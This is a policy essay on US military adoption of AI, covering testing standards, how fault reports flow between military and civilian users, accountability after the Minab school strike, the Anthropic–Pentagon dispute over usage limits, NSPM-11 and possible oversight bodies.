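The Pentagon's rules openly allow some risk of unintended attacks. In the glossary of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This is a sensible definition for a weapon, since one that never fires is useless. But it leaves the department to decide what is acceptable, and Hegseth's description of testing barriers as operational risks suggests he wants officials to accept more risk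 from the weapons themselves.

The risk could also spread to civilian users. If a large customer accepts a model after brief testing, its developer has less reason to test it thoroughly before selling it to anyone else. Little direct evidence shows that this has happened, and developers also have civilian customers who may demand more testing.

Supporters of faster adoption reply that delay also kills people. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If an enemy is attacking a base with cheap drones every night, a defence that stops most of them now is far better for the troops there than one that will stop nearly all of them next year.

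The reply is strong for a defence that fills an urgent gap, and Directive 3000.09 already allows for this by exempting many operator-supervised defences from senior review. The reply is much weaker for a new version of a model that the military already uses. If testers take an extra month over the new version, the officer still has last month's model. The officer only goes without the new version's improvements during that month, and for most paperwork and planning this is unlikely to lead to deaths.

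Fielding AI too hastily can also defeat its purpose. Gallego worries that a badly tested weapon could kill the troops it was supposed to protect. Kane and Chaudhry argue that, even without an accident, operators stop trusting a system and work around it when nobody has found out how it fails. The department could therefore meet its 30-day target with a model that soldiers avoid using.

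## How reports of AI failures cross the boundary

Suppose that Ferry, the invented route planner for supply trucks, reads engineers' reports on bridges before it picks a road. It runs on a commercial base model that drops a "not" from its summary of about one in every 1,000 long documents. Ferry could therefore send a loaded truck over a bridge that engineers had reported would not carry it. A hospital uses the same base model to summarise patient records, where the same error could lead staff to give penicillin to someone who should never have it. Either user could warn the other, but whether the warning arrives depends heavily on which of them finds the fault first.

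### When the army finds the fault first

An American convoy driver sees a weight limit that contradicts Ferry's output and tells her unit. The unit can tell the office that bought Ferry, since both are allowed to know the route. There seems to be no public deadline for reporting the problem, and a busy unit may just change the route without reporting it.

The developer is harder to reach. Its engineers need the original report, the faulty summary and the exact version of the model, and the report is probably classified because it shows where the trucks will go. The army can show it only to people who have a clearance and need it for their work. A company that serves classified networks will have some cleared staff, but they may not understand the base model, and they cannot tell uncleared colleagues what they have read. If a smaller contractor built Ferry on a licensed model, the report has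 to pass through that company too.

Contract terms can block a failure report even after someone has removed the secrets, by barring the developer from telling anyone how its product performed for the department.

The army or the developer could report the fault to CAISI, the civilian testing centre, though neither seems to be required to. If CAISI confirmed the fault in the public model, it could alert the developer. But CAISI no longer publishes its results, so the hospital would still not know.

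The hospital therefore depends on the developer's goodwill. The developer might quietly repair the model in its next update. The hospital's new summaries would then be safe, but nobody would have told its doctors to recheck the old ones.

State law would probably not help, because it is meant for much larger accidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents such as a catastrophic risk that materialises, or a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California State Assembly committee's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A truck on a weak bridge falls well short of that, and the law also has exceptions for federal work.

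### When a hospital finds it first

If a nurse notices that an AI-written summary recommends a drug listed as unsafe for the patient in the full record, the hospital can remove the patient's name and send the record to the developer that afternoon. Nobody at the hospital or the developer needs a security clearance. The hospital can also warn other hospitals, unless its contract prevents this.

The hospital's report is voluntary too, because the state laws impose duties on developers, not users. One patient's death from a bad summary would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California either. So ordinary faults are easier to report on the civilian side, but there is hardly any more obligation to report them.

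The developer can pass the warning to the Pentagon the same day, and has a good commercial reason to do so, because the department is a large customer and would be angry to find out later. The army may wait some time for the repair to reach an isolated network, but its officers can start checking Ferry's summaries by hand at once.

Reports of the same fault therefore pass much more easily from the hospital to the army than the other way, mostly because of the evidence they contain. A hospital can safely send a patient record with the name removed, but a bridge report that includes a convoy route is not safe to share.

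### Deadlines and recipients

A Senate bill would legally require reporting in the easier direction, from companies to the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it in October. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct by a model. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

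| Law or bill | Status | Developer's deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Proposed in October 2026 | 72 hours for security incidents, seven days for material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct | Pentagon |
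| Moran's bill | Proposed in June 2026 | Seven days | Commerce Department |

California's deadlines come from the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, and New York's from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The last row covers the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House. The bill would require the Commerce Department to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

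What triggers the reporting period matters more than its length. In Banks and Gillibrand's bill, the seven days begin when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a developer could spend a month deciding whether a missing "not" is material and still report on time. Gillibrand had proposed a stricter trigger in June, in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Under that bill, the period would also begin when the company discovered behaviour that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material".

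The $100 million threshold also leaves gaps. A large developer would have to report a fault in its base model, but a small firm that adapted the model into Ferry for $10 million would not have to report a fault it introduced.

Little in either Senate bill would send information back to civilians. Vincent describes the October bill's reports as going to the Pentagon. The June bill lists several Pentagon offices, the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, as recipients. CAISI is not on the list, and other federal agencies would get a report only if the defense secretary thought it appropriate. The secretary would have to notify Congress's two armed services committees within seven days, including about incidents the department discovered itself, but the reporting rules do not require the department to tell the developer about those.

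Civilians could still benefit indirectly, because a developer that has to investigate a fault for the Pentagon may repair it for all its users. The June bill also leaves other reporting duties in place, so a company would still have to report to California anything that the state's law covers.

Reports can move more freely from the states to Washington. California may share them with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The public sees less. The blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public records requests and that the state publishes only a yearly anonymised summary. The post adds that California can let developers comply with a federal reporting standard instead of its own. Accepting a standard that sends every report to the Pentagon would be unwise, because the state might never see them.

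Moran's bill would help civilian bodies most, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. How much it helped with military faults would depend on the reporting thresholds, which the department would write in consultation with developers and other experts. If the thresholds left out failures on classified networks, the bill would not help the hospital.

Companies may also hesitate to warn one another because competition law can make rivals nervous about exchanging information. Congress therefore protects companies that share cyberthreat data with the government. That protection lapsed in September 2025 and Congress renewed it in February 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework* (2026). It probably does not cover a missing "not", because that is a fault rather than an attack. Senators Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an amendment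 on collaboration over AI security risks, printed in the Congressional Record. It begins by defining antitrust laws, so it may be meant to offer AI companies similar protection.

### What two users learn by sharing

A fault that appears on average once in 1,000 uses may well not appear in the first 1,000. Each use has a 0.999 chance of going well, so the chance of 500 good uses in a row is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. This leaves about a 39% chance of the fault appearing within 500 uses. The same calculation gives about a 63% chance within 1,000 uses.

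Suppose the army and the hospital each summarise 500 documents. Each has a 63% chance of learning about the fault if they tell each other about failures, and a 39% chance if they don't. Sharing makes a difference when exactly one of them sees the fault, which happens about 48% of the time.

Sharing helps even more if people dismiss one missing word as a fluke and take the failure seriously only after seeing it twice. The chance of at least two failures is about 9% in 500 uses and 26% in 1,000. These figures assume somebody notices every failure. If users notice only half of the missing words, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 22% in 500 uses and 39% in 1,000.

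A record with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* uses without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses would be less than about 5%.

After 500 clean summaries, the hospital can therefore say only that the model probably fails less than once in 167 uses. If the army also had 500 clean summaries, combining the two records would lower that limit to about one in 333. Ruling out a fault as rare as one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean uses, or six users with 500 each.

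### When pooling misleads

The calculation treats all 1,000 documents as alike. Suppose the model drops a "not" only from badly scanned pages, about once in every 100. The army has 100 such pages, while the hospital has 900 clean, typed records. There is a 37% chance that the army's pages all come out right. If they do, the two users would put the limit at one failure in 333 after combining their results, although the army's real rate is one in 100. The army's own pages would have given a limit of three in 100, which is imprecise but correct.

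An average can mislead them too. If the army saw one failure, the combined rate would be one in 1,000, which is ten times too low for the army and too high for the hospital, whose typed records do not trigger the fault.

Pooling also gives misleading results when the army has changed the model or when the two users have different versions of it. Running a model on 500 nearly identical documents is closer to one test than to 500.

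Users should warn each other about failures even when their conditions differ, because a confirmed failure gives the other user something specific to test, and the test may take only an afternoon. They should combine records of failure-free use only when their conditions are similar, because such a record from different work is much less useful.

### The collision near Washington

Civil aviation shows what can happen when military and civilian users share a system but not their safety data. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, put most of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway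 approach and failing to review it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) also lists the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

The crash followed many warnings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In the thirteen months before the crash, about half the helicopter flights on the stretch of route where it happened exceeded the height limit at some point. Most helicopter flights on the routes near the airport were military.

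The Army knew almost none of this. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, take part in the main data-sharing programme or ask the FAA for data. Army pilots hardly used the Army's own reporting system. When a helicopter set off a collision alarm in an airliner, there was no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator that did find out changed its procedures, which is fairly direct evidence that sending reports back to operators is worthwhile.

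Secrecy explains little of the failure, because the Army had never gathered the data. Defense Department policy already required a programme to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described "miscommunication, or no communication, between at least the Army and FAA for years", according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026).

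Sharing alone might not have prevented the crash either. The FAA already had most of the data and still missed the danger. Air traffic controllers had proposed moving or removing the route after a near miss in 2013, without success. One overall figure even looked reassuring, because airliners near this airport received urgent collision warnings on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment suppresses those warnings close to the ground, so the figure didn't measure the risk at about 278 feet, where the two aircraft collided.

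Congress has since moved towards requiring more cooperation. The *ALERT Act* (2026), a House bill, has a section on notification after close encounters. In December 2026 negotiators from four committees agreed on a final version of the ROTOR Act, which would create a joint office for the FAA and the Defense Department. It would also stop routine military flights from using an exception that lets aircraft on sensitive missions fly without broadcasting their position, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The NTSB found that the missing broadcast did not contribute to this crash, because radar was tracking the helicopter.

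### The security case against wide sharing

An enemy can also use a fault report. If the army warned every customer about the wording that makes the model drop a "not", an enemy could use that wording in documents and leave them for the army to capture. The warning might also reveal which model the army uses and for what.

If the developer warned the public before its fix reached isolated military networks, the warning would describe a weakness that the army's systems still had.

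Wide distribution can also discourage people from reporting. A developer may be more open with one office than with recipients that include its competitors and its customers' lawyers.

These reasons for care are good, but they are weakest for the faults civilians most need to hear about. Anyone can buy access to the public model. An enemy who ran 3,000 long documents through it would have about a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one document in 1,000, so the army would protect little by hiding it. A fault in the army's own modifications is much harder for an enemy to find, and the hospital doesn't need a warning about it. The difficult case is a fault in the public model that only a rare trigger sets off. Keeping that fault secret until the developer has repaired every copy seems reasonable, as long as somebody sets a deadline for the repair.

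### Sharing a fault without its context

The army can often remove the context by reproducing the fault in harmless text. A tester with a security clearance writes documents of the same length and style, such as reports on an imaginary footbridge, and runs them through the public model until it drops a "not". This shows that the fault is in the base model and gives the developer an example with no secrets in it. Software makes it easy to run several thousand attempts. The method fails if the fault depends on details the tester has to leave out, and it still takes up a cleared tester's time.

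An intermediary could do the same work for many users. In the aviation programme that the Army had not joined, the MITRE Corporation removes identifying details from the data it receives and combines the results. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, so companies will evidently share sensitive data on those terms. But one airline reported waiting three to six months for its data to appear, and an AI developer might have replaced the model by then.

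CAISI could also share a test without describing the incident. It could test whether each developer's models miss negatives in long documents without revealing that the idea came from an army, and it might find the same fault in a competitor's model. But the hospital would not learn from a new test that it should recheck its old summaries. The developer would have to tell its customers which versions had the fault and when they were in use, which it could safely do once the army had installed the repair.

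## Who answers when military AI causes harm

When a hospital's AI system contributes to a patient's death, the family can sue the hospital and the developer, and a court can make both hand over their records. A regulator may also investigate without the hospital's permission. When an American military AI system contributes to a death, nearly everyone who can find out why works for the Defense Department. Outsiders can demand an explanation in several ways, but they mostly depend on the department for evidence.

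### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the day American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, though not as a final count. The fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

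American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the campaign through the Maven command system. The military has confirmed using advanced AI tools and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The fullest public account of AI's role in the Minab attack comes from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did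 not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

No official inquiry seems to have published a finding about AI's role. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had still published no findings by October 23. That day David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. It is also unclear whether Claude contributed to the recommendation, because Maven contains other software.

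### Who can demand an explanation

Six channels could produce an explanation for harm like this, or make someone answer for it.

| Channel | What it can see | What it can compel | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Nearly everything, including classified logs | Testimony, discipline, trials, new procedures | Commanders' interest in the result |
| Pentagon inspector general | Most department records | Documents, and testimony from people outside government | The defense secretary can halt sensitive investigations, and the president can dismiss the inspector |
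| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and subpoenaed records | Documents, testimony, conditions on spending | Members of the majority may not want to act, and officials can delay |
| Courts | Evidence from the two sides | Damages, and orders to act or stop | State secrets, and immunity for combat and for contractors |
| Press | Leaks, witnesses, public records | Only the release of records, by suing for them | Classification, and sources' fear of prosecution |
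| Supplier | Its own model, but often not how the military uses it | Very little once the model is installed | Contract terms, and the threat of losing defence work |

The chain of command has the best evidence, and it can establish what part software played. The Navy did this in 1988, after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members thought a fighter was diving towards them. The Navy published an edited report within two months, but officials did not admit until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

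The Pentagon has taken much longer over Minab. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. An election is not a legitimate reason for delay, though others, such as protecting intelligence sources, may justify some of it.

Punishing anyone can be difficult when each person made only part of the mistake. Suppose Ferry, a fictional AI route planner, sends a truck over a weak bridge because its summary of the engineers' report left out the word "not". The engineers had reported the weakness correctly, the officer who approved the route had only two minutes to check it, and the commander who adopted Ferry relied on tests that never covered bridge reports. A military court might find that none of them was careless enough to convict.

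The department has also removed some of the people whose job was to prevent such harm. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told her that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, though they were not assessing Minab in particular.

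The inspector general is more independent than a commander but still works inside the department. The defense secretary can stop an investigation that would need sensitive operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The office still published critical findings in December 2025 about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen, even though he had declined to be interviewed.

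Congress can see secrets that courts and reporters cannot, and it controls the Pentagon's funding. In 2025 it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. But individual members have little power on their own. In July, lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by the 26th when the findings would be released. Because Crow is a Democrat and Republicans controlled the House, he could not enforce that deadline with a subpoena.

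Most of what the public knows about AI's part at Minab comes from the press, but nobody outside the review can check whether Bloomberg's sources described the evidence fairly. A reporter investigating a hospital could compare a source's account with court filings or a regulator's report.

### Why courts rarely hear these cases

Whether a victim can sue depends heavily on who they are and where the harm happened. If Ferry sent a truck through a bridge in Texas and it crushed a passing car, the driver's family could sue the government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act. They might still lose if a judge decided that adopting Ferry was a policy choice, which the law shields from such suits. The soldier driving the truck could not sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that service members cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service.

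The Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims from "combatant activities" in wartime. Families of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the companies that built Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the whole case, *Koohi v. United States*, because the deaths resulted from combat. Four years later, the United States agreed in a settlement with Iran to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, but no court ever tried the question of fault.

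The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* gives suppliers a second defence. A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father argued that its escape hatch was badly designed. The court held that a military contractor is protected from such claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

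This defence fits commercial AI badly. A developer trains its base model for the general public, so it would struggle to show that the government specified the feature that failed. It would have a stronger case if the military had ordered the change that caused the harm, such as making the model rarely refuse requests. The third condition helps safety because it gives a developer a legal reason to report known faults.

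Even a lawsuit that the law allows can fail because the evidence is secret. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the widows of three civilians who died in a 1948 bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, saying that the report would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and said little about the secret equipment on board. In a case about Ferry, the government could likewise ask the court to keep Ferry's logs secret, and those logs might be the only evidence of what went wrong.

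These barriers exist for sensible reasons. A commander should not have to choose targets with a future lawsuit in mind, and an enemy could use a trial to learn how a weapon works. But together, the barriers mean that lawsuits, which provide much of the accountability in civilian life, provide very little when the harm happens in war.

### The supplier as an informal check

A company that sells AI to the military can refuse to sell it for some purposes, or ask afterwards how the military used it. Nobody gave suppliers this role, and most do not seem to want it. Anthropic tried to take on this role, and the resulting dispute shows how much a supplier can do.

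Anthropic gave its military customers more freedom than it gave the public. Its usage policy for them permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. The company dropped most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

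It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons operating "without human involvement", according to Fox News. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, also said later that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

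The department also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the department had a good reason to reject the arrangement, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

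Anthropic had much less control than the word "veto" suggests. Once a model was on the department's systems, the company could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The two limits existed only in the contract, so the company would probably have learned of a breach from a contractor or a newspaper.

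After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use.

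### Measures against Anthropic and the lawsuits

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the clause. He threatened to exclude the company from defence work as a security risk, or to treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The government announced its bans the next day, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out the company's products. In early March the Pentagon formalised the supply-chain risk label under two laws. Even the NRC turned down a request to use Claude.

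The government kept some contact with Anthropic. On March 4, the day the company received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

The two courts that ruled on the labels applied different laws:

| | California district court, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
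|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Did Anthropic fit it? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish the company for its criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
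| Result | Label set aside | Label stands |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had good intentions. In response to the point that the company cannot alter an installed model, the court said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department will need new versions because it cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product.

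The appeals court's point about new versions is reasonable, but it would apply to any developer. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its lack of trust in this particular company. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that distrust and the unpredictability of AI were enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That standard leaves the department wide discretion.

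Both courts allow the department to choose its suppliers. The California judge objected to the punishment that went with the choice, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018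 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

The department replaced Anthropic quickly. In May, eight companies signed agreements and accepted the phrase "for lawful operational use", Vincent reported: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. By September 10, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and said the Maven work had moved months earlier. He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, which seems right.

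### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

In June the White House turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all the national security agencies. Its memorandum, NSPM-11, rules out arrangements that would let a company disable a system. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval. In the memorandum, that condition seems to apply only to modifications, but the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies it to disabling and degrading as well.

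The rule changes little on networks where a supplier already cannot reach its model. It matters more where the company runs the model on its own computers and could update it overnight. Requiring approval helps safety there, because an unannounced update could invalidate the military's earlier tests. It could also delay repairs, because a developer that fixed the missing "not" for hospitals would need permission before fixing the same fault for the army.

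It is less clear whether a written usage limit breaks the rule. Anthropic's contract terms gave it no technical means of stopping anyone. But the Pentagon has little need to settle the question, because its January strategy already requires "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

The memorandum's rule on dropping companies that repeatedly act against its policies covers subcontractors and applies as far as the law permits. It requires a "pattern of conduct" but does not specify how many refusals make one. An agency can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having failed, or for convenience, which does not. Agencies can also use the one-year exceptions, for example to keep testing a company's model.

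On paper, the termination rule also protects civil liberties, because the same policies forbid using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech. A company that repeatedly helped an agency spy on Americans illegally could lose its contracts, but the agency that ordered the spying would normally decide whether to end them. Someone the agency spied on could not sue to enforce the memorandum, because under its own terms it creates no legal rights against the government.

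The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes finding and fixing malfunctions, but its public text never uses the term again. The classified annex may use it, but the public still cannot tell who has to investigate when a system fails.

### Private limits and public authority

There is a serious case against letting suppliers set limits. Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. Another company might use the same power to get better terms, or to stop the military from defending an ally the company disliked. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. He objects to a company supplying a system that a mission depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses.

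This objection is much stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on autonomous targeting. Whether surveillance law has kept up with AI is a political question that Congress should answer. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets on its own is largely an engineering question, on which its maker has useful knowledge. A crane manufacturer can state a maximum load without claiming authority over the building site. The customer may know more about the conditions there, but would be unwise to treat the manufacturer's figure as an attempt to take over.

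The Pentagon's answer, that the law is the limit, works only if someone can enforce the law. On this point, the case for the surveillance limit is stronger. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a foreign surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. They had no way to find out because the programme was secret. If civilian regulators are also absent, the remaining checks on a classified use are the agency's own lawyers, its inspector general and a few members of Congress.

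The direct loss from removing supplier limits is probably small. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and the department needed only months to replace most of it. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two uses but left the department free to pursue them with another model, so such limits are a poor substitute for a regulator.

The indirect loss could be larger if other suppliers become afraid to object. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

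In its memorandum justifying the label, the Pentagon also held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude. A cautious supplier might reasonably decide not to ask how the military uses its product, even if it concludes from the majority's opinion that signing the "lawful use" clause would leave it safe to report faults and give advice.

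## Arrangements between full exemption and full civilian control

A government has options between exempting defence from outside oversight and putting it under a civilian regulator. It could create an advisory board, let civilians with security clearances test the underlying models, write common standards, pair a defence regulator with a civilian one, or set up a joint civilian-defence task force. Governments already use versions of all five, though mostly for nuclear safety and computer security.

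An invented case makes these arrangements easier to compare. Suppose a contractor tunes a commercial model to create Lookout, a system that studies drone pictures and suggests targets to officers. Its engineers tune and test it on a range in northern Europe, where it does well. The army then sends it to a dry country, where it starts to label civilian water tankers as military fuel trucks. The base model could tell the two apart, but Lookout has partly lost this ability. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how repeated tuning for one setting can make a model worse in places that its original training covered but its testers never tried. In the third week, an analyst removes a water tanker from a target list and assumes the error was a one-off.

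### An advisory board with a right to an answer

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can inspect American nuclear weapons plants and demand answers, but it cannot close them. In 2020 it had about 90 staff, including 10 resident inspectors who watched daily work at five sites and wrote weekly reports, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020). The energy secretary, whom DNFSB's *Our Mission and History* calls the "operator and regulator" of the plants, must respond to the board's recommendations and report on particular problems when the board orders it. The board has found that recommendations work best for problems shared by many sites, and that orders to report get faster answers.

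A board for military AI would also need resident inspectors, cleared to read the logs of Lookout, the army's image-recognition system. An inspector who read a month of logs might see that analysts at several posts had each removed a tanker or two that Lookout had wrongly identified, too few for any one analyst to worry. The board could then order the army to report how often Lookout makes this mistake, while letting the army keep using it. The public might learn that the board had asked about a fault in an image-recognition system, but probably not where the army was using it.

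The main objection to such a board is that the department can withhold information from it. Neugeboren reported that the Energy Department had denied the nuclear board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. An AI board without the logs would know only what the army chose to tell it. The nuclear board is also weakened by empty seats, which nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' appeal, blames on recent administrations of both parties.

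Supporters can reply that energy secretaries accepted the board's advice for twenty years, and that Congress could write a stronger law. For example, the law could let members stay until their replacements arrive and give senior staff permanent power to order reports. The public also knows about the recent refusals because the board has to report them to Congress. If the department had refused one of its own offices, probably nobody outside would have heard.

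### Civilian testers for the base model

Civilians could instead test the base model while the military tests the finished system. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this civilian testing through voluntary agreements. The Energy Department's weapons agency leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. So the government already employs people who have clearances and know how to evaluate models.

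These testers need to see the model, preferably with its safeguards off, but not the army's targets. They cannot compel anyone to cooperate while testing is voluntary. *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (Nextgov, 2025) describes a Senate bill that would change that by keeping advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria, with the Energy Department in charge of testing. The department has secure laboratories, but it also makes warheads, so it is an odd choice if the aim is for someone outside defence to do the testing.

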